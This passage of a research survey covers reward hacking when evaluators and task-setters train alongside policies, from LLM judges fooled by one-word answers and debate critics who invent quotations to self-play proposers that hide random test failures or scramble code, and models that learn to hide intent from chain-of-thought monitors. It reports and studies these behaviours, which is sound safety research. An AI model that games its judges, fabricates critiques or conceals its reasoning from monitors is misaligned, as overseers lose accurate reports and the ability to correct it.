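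An accurate discriminator can also give poor guidance. The student learns from comparisons within a group of its own answers to one prompt, but the discriminator learns only to score the teacher's answer above them. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that, for a given average score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If the student answers score 1 and −1 instead, the loss rises to 0.181, even if the first answer really is better. Training therefore pushes the discriminator to erase the differences the student needs. Standard methods then divide each score's distance from the group average by the group's spread, so tiny differences, including those caused by noise or an irrelevant detail, can become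 full-sized rewards.

### Attacking the reward model first

Designers can also look for a reward model's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), researchers use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to produce answers that a leading reward model scores incorrectly, then add those answers to the reward model's training data. They report that the resulting reward models are harder to hack and lead to better policies.

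*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares two strengths of adversarial training for reward models. Policies trained with either of the resulting reward models strayed less from the original model than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. The judge's preference is evidence that these policies didn't stray less merely because they learned less. The reward model given the stronger adversarial training had a higher error on held-out data than the ordinary one but still produced better policies. Choosing between those two by held-out error alone would have meant picking the one that is easier to exploit.

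Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector for exploits of a frozen reward model. A "Hacker" policy searches for weaknesses in the reward model while an "Auditor" learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary RLHF. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it was not rewarded for sycophancy, and an Auditor trained in one area helped suppress exploits in others.

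A stricter test of all these defences would be to freeze the hardened evaluator and train a new attacker against it, as with the repaired versions of KataGo.

### Detecting exploits when the evaluator moves

When a reward model is frozen, designers can at least compare its scores over time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps climbing while results on separate tests peak and then decline. If the evaluator is also learning, its scores from different points in training may not be comparable. Adding 10 to every score leaves GAD's loss unchanged, so a rise in the average reward need not mean that the student has improved or found an exploit. In GAIL, a discriminator might output 0.5 for everything because the policy imitates the expert perfectly or because the discriminator fails to detect an obvious difference.

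The success rate on the task itself is a better guide where designers can measure it. For example, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on the sum of two fixed rewards, one for correct answers and one for short ones. The total rose as correctness collapsed, because a short guess is easier to produce than a correct solution. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model replied with only 1, but the answer is 4. Separate plots of the two rewards would have shown the problem, which was not visible in the total.

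An evaluator needs to be tested on the current policy's outputs, because a fixed set of examples can miss flaws that the policy exploits. Hong and colleagues' reward model judged 89.4 per cent of a standard set of solutions correctly before training began, yet the policy still found a way to exploit it. When they updated the model during training to protect it, its accuracy on that set stayed at around 89.7 per cent, so the test barely distinguished the protected version from the vulnerable one.

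Something other than the evaluator has to judge those examples. Wolf and colleagues used their gold model and looked at the whole distribution of scores as well as the average. At high KL, the proxy and gold distributions moved apart again in every round, which the averages did not fully reveal. The gold model had also labeled the proxies' training data, so the proxies could share any blind spots it has. Ma and colleagues used three judge models that had no part in training. Their absolute scores varied widely (the same GAD-trained Qwen student averaged 48.7, 42.6 and 45.1), but all three rated the same method higher.

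A held-out judge loses some of its independence once designers use it to choose between models. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and, among those whose answers were of acceptable length, reported the one that GPT-4o scored highest. They also asked people to compare answers. In almost all the comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30 per cent of the time. These human judgements are the strongest evidence that the co-trained discriminator led to real improvement, but people saw answers only from checkpoints that had passed the length filter. That filter would have removed the exploit that the frozen discriminator produced.

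## Policies that exploit AI judges, critics and monitors

Developers use language models as judges that score answers, critics that look for faults and monitors that watch for misbehaviour. Unlike a numerical reward model, which only returns a score, these evaluators can reason about an answer and explain their verdict, but a wrong answer can still persuade them, for example by sounding authoritative. The policy and evaluator are often closely related models, or even the same model, so they may miss the same errors.

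### Near-empty answers that pass as correct

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, found when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then returned yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently approved.

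Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty responses to five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openings and the word "Solution" in three other languages. None of them contains an answer, so every approval is a false positive. The last column gives the highest false positive rate for any one response on any one question set.

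| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5 72B approved the single word "Solution" as an answer to past problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, 90.9 per cent of the time. A hypothetical policy that could solve 40 per cent of these problems would more than double its reward by answering "Solution" every time instead.

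Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave few false positives and agreed well with human verdicts, but the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6 per cent to zero. Perhaps a large model that sees the question solves it, then approves its own solution instead of the response. Leaving out the question helped much less on open-ended questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts somewhat reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's rate, but more than tripled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate.

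Zhao and colleagues trained a more robust judge, Master-RM, on 160,000 responses that a larger model had marked right or wrong. They added 20,000 examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution, labelled them all wrong, and checked that none matched the ten test responses. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o did. However, most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. Multi-sub RM, an earlier model trained from the same starting model on the 160,000 responses alone, already wrongly accepted the test responses only 1.1 per cent of the time on average.

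Phrases similar to those on the list can also fool judges. For example, "mental process" fooled GPT-4o on 16.1 per cent of the arithmetic problems. Master-RM's low rates on ten fixed responses therefore don't show how often a newly trained attacker would fool it.

### One model as author and judge

A model can exploit a judge even when the model isn't being trained. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. The judge scored college application essays from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote each essay five times. Three people also graded each version using the same criteria.

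The judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from how GPT-3.5 scores essays. The inflation was worse when both roles could see three earlier drafts instead of one. When they saw different numbers of drafts, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that the two roles came to misread the grading criteria in the same way.

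GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem, which led Pan and colleagues to suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible. Zhao and colleagues' later results with large judges make that less certain. Using separate models as author and judge isn't enough to prevent the problem either if the author model trains against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the judge. The policy learned to add fake judge or critic comments to its solutions. About 90 per cent of solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, while the reward rose and accuracy fell.

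### Prover-verifier games

Designers can prepare an evaluator for misleading answers by training it on them. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed a game between two learners. A verifier with limited abilities earns reward for correct yes-or-no answers. A more powerful prover sends it a message and earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. The designers want the result to have two properties:

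- Completeness means that some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim.
- Soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false claim.

The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to use any information in its messages, including signs that the answer is no, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, it can choose a rule that accepts only messages it can check. The prover's best response is then to supply a real proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that reaching an equilibrium of this second version is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

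In one experiment, each image contained a blue or a red plus sign, and the verifier could examine only part of the image. The prover told the verifier where to look and earned reward if the verifier classified the plus as blue. The prover learned to point to the blue plus when there was one, and otherwise to the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier learned to reject.

Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further, or optimised its messages directly. The verifier still rejected at least 99 per cent of false claims. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always wanted it to be right, rejected none. (The paper's tables call these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of zero. The text also calls them specificity, which is the share of false claims rejected.)

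Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the game to language models and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round has three steps:

1. A small verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training set contains equal numbers of both, written by the original prover and by provers from earlier rounds.
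2. A larger model trains as the prover, with a prompt that assigns it one of two roles at random. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The new solutions enter the mixture for the next verifier, and both models restart from their original weights.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution fits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. All other solutions earn −1. Suppose three attempts score 3, 1 and −1, so that V′ is 2, 0 and −2. The helpful prover earns 2 for the first if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong, but −1 for each of the others either way. The helpful prover therefore earns a positive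 reward for a correct solution only if that solution is also more convincing than average.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to mislead them. These provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two kinds of attack until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of attack are far from a complete test.

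They also gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to check each solution, and collected about 16,000 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and more of them were correct. A prover trained only for correct answers solved even more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible and people judged them less accurately.

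The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot. In this pilot study, ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain some of the decline in their accuracy, although practice should have improved it. If the effect is real, the training that made the verifiers harder to fool also produced solutions that were more likely to fool people.

### Critics and debaters trained by self-play

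In a debate, a critic looks for faults in another model's answer and a judge decides who is right. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their experiment by training one model to play both solver and critic. The frozen judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent with the judge alone and at 74.7 per cent with the critic. The critic closed 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent that the model reached when its reward came from an answer key. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed close to its peak as training went on, which would be valuable to designers who have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop.

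Part of this difference may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A second experiment gives better evidence that the arguments themselves helped. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, less reliable after a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic.

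The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because the critic received more reward when the judge rejected those solutions.

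Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. They describe concurrent work by Wells and others in which accuracy improved but the critic won by raising spurious objections. They note that the model had largely mastered the study's easier problems before training began.

A debater can become more persuasive and win more often without making the judge more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) distinguishes a debater's win rate from the judge's accuracy when two copies of that debater argue opposite sides. In an invented example, a new debater might win 70 per cent of its debates against an older one while the judge's accuracy stays at 60 per cent. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of a worse outcome, in which debaters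 become more capable than their judge and training may reward sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible.

Designers can avoid rewarding persuasion if they have an answer key. In *MADA-RL* (2026), the critic reads several generators' answers and then gives its own, which is scored against the answer key rather than by a judge. The main part of its training signal is 2(R − a), where R is 1 if the critic is correct and 0 otherwise, and a is the generators' average accuracy. A correct critic gets 1.5 from this term if only a quarter of the generators were right, but 0 if they all were, so it gains most by correcting errors.

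Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on code and logic problems without training the debaters. Critiques helped only when the critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. In their preliminary tests, using a critic that did not train with the solver was no better than using none, so a critic may also need to keep up with the solver's changing behaviour.

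It is unclear how far results with AI judges apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title a difference between people and weaker models. Its debaters are not allowed to concede and are instructed to make winning their main objective. If people benefit more from such debates, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate could help human supervisors.

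### When joint training makes an evaluator more robust

Training an evaluator alongside a policy exposes the evaluator to the policy's latest exploits, but it also trains the policy to fool the evaluator. Both effects seem to have occurred in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment.

Training a verifier alongside its prover is not enough to make it robust. The verifier that accepted every false claim in Anil and colleagues' experiment had also been trained this way, but its prover was not trained to mislead it. An evaluator needs deceptive training examples and labels that don't depend on its own verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues took their labels from an answer key. If a verifier learned from its own approvals instead, a successful exploit would enter its training data as a correct solution.

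The verifier's size relative to the prover also seems to matter. Kirchner and colleagues' training worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier used only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. That would fit Pan and colleagues' suspicion about shared misreadings. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly tuned settings could also explain both failures.

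Even with correct labels, a verifier may learn to recognise a prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. Under another reward that Kirchner and colleagues tried, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed styles so different that a very small classifier could easily tell them apart throughout training. A verifier could then do well by recognising the sneaky style, but it would be unprepared for a misleading solution in the helpful style. Under the main reward, the two provers became hard to tell apart in later rounds.

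The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different prompts, so anyone who deploys the helpful prover also deploys a model that has practised writing convincing errors. Designers could discard the sneaky prover if it were a separate model, but they would have to train and store two models.

### Keeping monitors out of the reward

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, for signs of misbehaviour. Designers usually have no record of what the model intended that is as reliable as an answer key to a mathematics problem, so they can't easily correct the monitor's mistakes. Training against such a monitor can teach the model to keep misbehaving without showing its intent.

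Designers can avoid this by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. The policy then gains no reward from satisfying the monitor, so the monitor's warnings remain more useful as evidence of misbehaviour. However, designers can't use those warnings directly to train the misbehaviour away and have to respond in other ways, such as by repairing the task that led to it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but adds that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training could make such monitoring less reliable. OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had accidentally scored chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models, which let the reasoning affect the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences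 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI has since released many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use, and has added results to the system cards (published safety reports) of models from o3 to GPT-5.4 thinking. Repeating the tests on successive models could show whether monitoring is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents the models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring, but treats monitoring as only one safeguard alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

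## Language models that set each other tasks

An AI judge can replace human graders, and proposer-solver self-play also replaces the humans who write the tasks. One language model, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. The two train at the same time and are often a single model with two different prompts. Designers want tasks that the solver can learn from, and they usually estimate this with the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, training has no better and worse attempts to compare, so the proposer usually earns the most reward for tasks with a solve rate in between.

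### Rewards for the right difficulty

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes and solves short coding problems. Its proposer earns

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

*R-Zero* (2025), which trains on mathematics problems, uses a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

1 − 2|s − ½|.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, apply self-play to questions about long documents. Their reward has the same peak but falls away faster on either side:

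exp(−(s − ½)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert bugs into real software and then repair them. The model receives a reward of −1 for inserting a bug that fails a set of validity checks. For a valid bug, it receives −0.8 if s, the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. The reward for a valid bug equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8.

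The table compares the four rewards when the solver makes eight attempts.

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPELL | Self-Play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Absolute Zero and Self-Play SWE-RL give the highest reward for a single success, but a proposer can't safely aim that low. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The expected reward for a valid bug is then

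1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This is −0.28 at p = 0.05, 0.37 at p = 0.26 and 0.09 at p = 0.5. Wei and colleagues put the best target, p*, at around 0.2, but solving for the maximum gives 0.26. With eight attempts, p* is also 0.26 for Absolute Zero's reward, while it is 0.5 for R-Zero and SPELL.

### Tasks that stay at the target forever

The solve rate does not show why attempts fail. Suppose p* is 0.5 and the proposer asks the solver to guess whether the test will randomly draw 0 or 1. Every answer passes half the time, so the proposer earns its maximum expected reward in every round. The solver's reward varies only by luck, so the solver learns nothing. For the bug-writing reward, guessing a number from 1 to 4 would do almost as well, since a target of 0.25 also earns an expected 0.37.

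Wei and colleagues work through how a proposer could do this with software, even as the designers tighten the rules.

1. The proposer writes a test that passes at random with probability p*.
2. If tests have to give the same result every time, the test can compute its verdict from the text of the solver's code. The same code always gets the same verdict, but different repairs pass or fail unpredictably.
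3. If the original, working program has to pass, the test can recognise it and make an exception.
4. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can hide the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver can't find it.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the last version is not strictly dominant, meaning that it is not always the proposer's best strategy whatever the solver does. A solver that can't understand the scrambled code could still make the program worse and so spoil the proposer's reward, though it has no incentive to. They present all four versions as theoretical possibilities and suggest that a proposer with no awareness of its training setup might never design one. But some real tests already pass or fail unpredictably, so a proposer could come across a weak version by accident, and training would then reinforce it.

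In a narrower variant, which needs no randomness, the proposer finds one parameter that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it, for example by giving the solver longer and longer numbers to multiply. It can also chain tasks together and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver gets each task right 80 per cent of the time, it completes a chain of six 26 per cent of the time. Once it has improved to 90 per cent, a chain of 13 brings its success rate back to 25 per cent. The solver learns, but only about one kind of task, and its progress eventually stops.

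Wei and colleagues therefore recommend stopping self-play before the proposer specialises, whereas designers of a Go system would let it run until the player had fully explored its options. They also recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued human examples, because the two players may do better by communicating in a private code than in ordinary language.

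### Impossible tasks and regret

The problem of rewarding a task-setter is older than language-model self-play. In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent called Alice moves around an environment and then stops, and a second agent, Bob, has to undo or repeat what she did. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Alice's reward is proportional to

max(0, t_B − t_A),

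and Bob's is proportional to −t_B. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, she earns 7 units. Once he can do it in 5, she earns nothing and has to find something new. Because Alice has already carried out the task, Bob should be able to as well, provided that her actions are reversible or the environment can be reset. The bug-writing system has a similar guarantee, since restoring the original program always fixes the bug. But a solution that exists may still be impossible to find, as in the scrambled program.

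Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, removed even that guarantee. For each query q, the solver writes G answers, which a reward model scores. If V(q) is their average score,

V(q) = (1/G) Σ R(q, aⱼ),

the proposer's reward is −V(q). This is a zero-sum game with no target rate, so the proposer does best with queries that no one can answer well. The only restraint is a penalty for moving away from the original model. After 1,000 training iterations, one query asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank.

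A generator that earns reward only when the protagonist does badly will build mazes with no way out. PAIRED was meant to avoid this by rewarding the generator with regret, the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The generator then earns 0 for a maze that neither agent can solve, and also 0 for one that both always solve.

With regret as the reward, the proposer also gains nothing on average by asking solvers to guess a random bit, because two solvers that each guess correctly half the time have the same expected score. But this depends on how designers estimate regret. If they compare the antagonist's best score in eight attempts with the protagonist's average, the apparent regret is about 0.996 − 0.5 ≈ 0.5, because the antagonist almost always guesses correctly at least once.

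Regret has other weaknesses even when it is estimated well. If the antagonist is no better than the protagonist, the proposer gets no reward for a useful task that both could learn. If the antagonist is slightly better at long multiplication, the proposer could keep setting longer multiplications, so regret does not prevent a narrow curriculum. Regret also does not measure whether a skill is worth learning. The generator can also create a difference between the two agents by treating them unequally, as in the failed robot experiment, where the joint forces were stronger for the protagonist.

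### What happens in longer runs

Kuba and colleagues found that play eventually degenerated into nonsense in some of their experiments. With one reward model, the solver began answering most queries in Python code, even when this was clearly unhelpful. The solver was therefore exploiting a flaw in its evaluator, in addition to the problem with the opponent's queries.

Their remedy was a second score, from a frozen copy of the original model, for how clear the query was and how good the answer was. If V_Q(q) is its average, the proposer now earns

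−V(q) + V_Q(q),

and the solver receives the same extra score for each answer. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely. The test results say little about that claim, since the model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with its original version, against 40.1 per cent without the extra score and 40.9 per cent after ordinary training on data. The new reward may also have a loophole. It is highest when the frozen model likes the answers and the reward model does not, so the proposer could gain by finding queries on which its two evaluators disagree.

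The clearest evidence that proposers drift comes from formal mathematics. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. Its reward for difficulty was 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always failed or if s was in the top 30 per cent of the batch.

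With this reward alone, over 80 per cent of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". The conclusions also became much longer, and solving these theorems did not help the solver make progress on the original problems. The proposer could not use a coin toss in Lean, because a theorem cannot be true at random, but it could still adjust difficulty by making statements more convoluted. This looks much like the one-parameter strategy that Wei and colleagues described.

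Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, a third copy of the model that scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and its clarity. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a theorem had to score well on both. The share of "A or B" conclusions then stayed close to the share in the original theorems. In one case, the proposer wrote a version of a geometry problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural step in proving the full result.

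A curve fitted to the results projected that the solver would eventually prove 7 per cent more theorems than with reinforcement learning alone. The projection changed by about 1 per cent when Bailey and colleagues varied the data behind it, so the gain is probably real. However, they had to identify flaws in the proposed theorems themselves, by looking through the output of a long test run, and then tell the Guide to mark them down. Since the Guide is frozen, a proposer that trained for longer might find flaws that the Guide's instructions don't cover, as policies do with other fixed judges.

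### One model in three roles

SPELL uses one model in three roles. A questioner reads some documents and writes a question with a reference answer, a responder answers it from a larger set of documents, and a verifier decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Because the roles share a model, a fault in one can affect the training of the others. Yang and colleagues reduce the main opportunities for reward hacking in each role separately.

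The questioner could write questions that need no documents, or give wrong reference answers. If the responder can answer a question without the documents, the system discards it and the questioner earns −0.5. A badly formatted question earns −1. Yang and colleagues argue that wrong reference answers usually produce solve rates near 0 or 1, where the reward is low. But an ambiguous question could still earn the maximum. If a document gives two possible dates and the reference answer is one of them, the responder may match it about half the time, as with the random bit.

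The responder earns a reward of 1 if its response contains the reference answer or if most of eight verifier judgements accept the response. The verifier allows correct answers with different wording to earn the reward, and removing it lowered the average score on a set of long-document tests from 47.2 to 44.0. However, a wrong answer also needs to pass only one of the two checks. For example, a response that listed every plausible answer would pass the text-matching check.

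The verifier judges each case eight times and earns reward when a judgement agrees with the majority. By itself, this rewards consistent mistakes as much as correct decisions, so Yang and colleagues select training cases in which the majority agrees with the text-matching rule. Without this selection, the average score fell to 45.7, below the 46.8 they got by not training the verifier at all.

### Filtering tasks before training

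Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of reward matters less than which tasks enter training. In their main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model writes a Python program and an input for it, then predicts what the program will print. A filter called the gate runs each program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs. With the gate off, any response in the right format enters training.

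They also varied the source of each reward. A grounded solver is rewarded for matching the program's real output, while an ungrounded solver's reward is the share of 16 answers that agree with its own. The proposer's reward is always 1 − s, but s is calculated from real outputs if the proposer is grounded and from the output it claimed if it is ungrounded. The second task replaces Python with a language of 15 operations whose programs always produce a single integer.

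| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | On | 67% | 63% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

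In Python, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it collapsed. The ungrounded solvers collapsed because agreeing on any answer earns full reward. Within about 200 steps, they earned almost the maximum while getting almost nothing right. The grounded solvers failed because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects, so even the true output was no longer useful for training.

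Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried was sufficient without the gate, and they call the collapse irreversible. Results from the small language qualify the first claim, because both grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. Programs in that language can't give ambiguous outputs, so the language already excludes some of what the gate would reject. The paper does not describe testing irreversibility by restoring the gate after a collapse.

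In Python, with the gate off and an ungrounded solver, a grounded proposer, which had access to the truth, led to a faster collapse than an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the grounded proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers could agree more quickly, whether or not they were right. The comparison covers only two runs, and in the small language the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 38 against 18 per cent. Still, the Python result is a reason not to assume that giving one role better information will make the whole system safer.

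When the gate let through 5 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy on the main task barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65.1 per cent when the gate let through 20 per cent of these programs, but fell to 0.4 per cent when it let through 40 per cent. Even then, an average that included other kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting value, so a designer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

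In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent when the gate stayed strict. Oddly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, though some of the difference may be variation between runs.

The gate checks only whether a task is valid, so it can admit tasks that are not worth solving. Bailey and colleagues' proposer drifted towards useless theorems even though Lean already provided reliable checking. Running a program twice would also fail to detect a fair coin toss half the time, and would never catch a result that looks random but is always the same for a given input. Even Pu and colleagues' stable runs stopped improving, because by the end fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks were entering the training data.

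### Whether the proposer should keep learning

Designers could prevent a proposer from learning any of these tricks by freezing it, but then the solver runs out of useful tasks. Bailey and colleagues' solver quickly mastered the tasks a frozen proposer could offer. In SPELL, freezing the questioner lowered the average score from 47.2 to 42.6, a larger drop than any other change to the questioner caused. Wei and colleagues' model also did worse when it trained only on stored bugs from an earlier run.

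A similar trade-off appears when the tasks are attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, from June 2025, trains an attacker to write prompts that draw out harmful replies and a defender to answer safely. An attacker trained against a fixed defender could keep using whatever already worked, and it learned a narrower range of attacks than one whose defender was also learning. When both sides learn, each successful defence forces the attacker to look for something new, as in hide-and-seek. Training both sides also produced a more robust defender.

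Another option is to keep training the proposer but stop rewarding it for difficulty. Wei and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for any bug that passed the validity checks and −1 for any that failed. The repair results were almost as good as with the full reward, perhaps because eight attempts give only a noisy estimate of difficulty. This reward removes the incentive to hold the solver at p*, but it leaves the proposer free to write easy bugs. When asked for bugs without detailed guidance, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes. Asking it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements worked better, so in this system the instructions seem to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

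## When an agent gains by altering another agent's rewards or observations

A proposer influences its solver by writing tasks, as its designers intended. Some agents can also influence things they weren't meant to, such as another agent's reward or the camera image that agent acts on. Before training, designers can use a diagram to work out part of an agent's incentive to do this.

### Incentives in a causal influence diagram

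A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, without forming loops. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the numbers it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't measure, so it relies on a step count. In the paper's diagram, arrows run from activity to the step count, from the step count to the recommendation, and from both activity and the recommendation to fitness.

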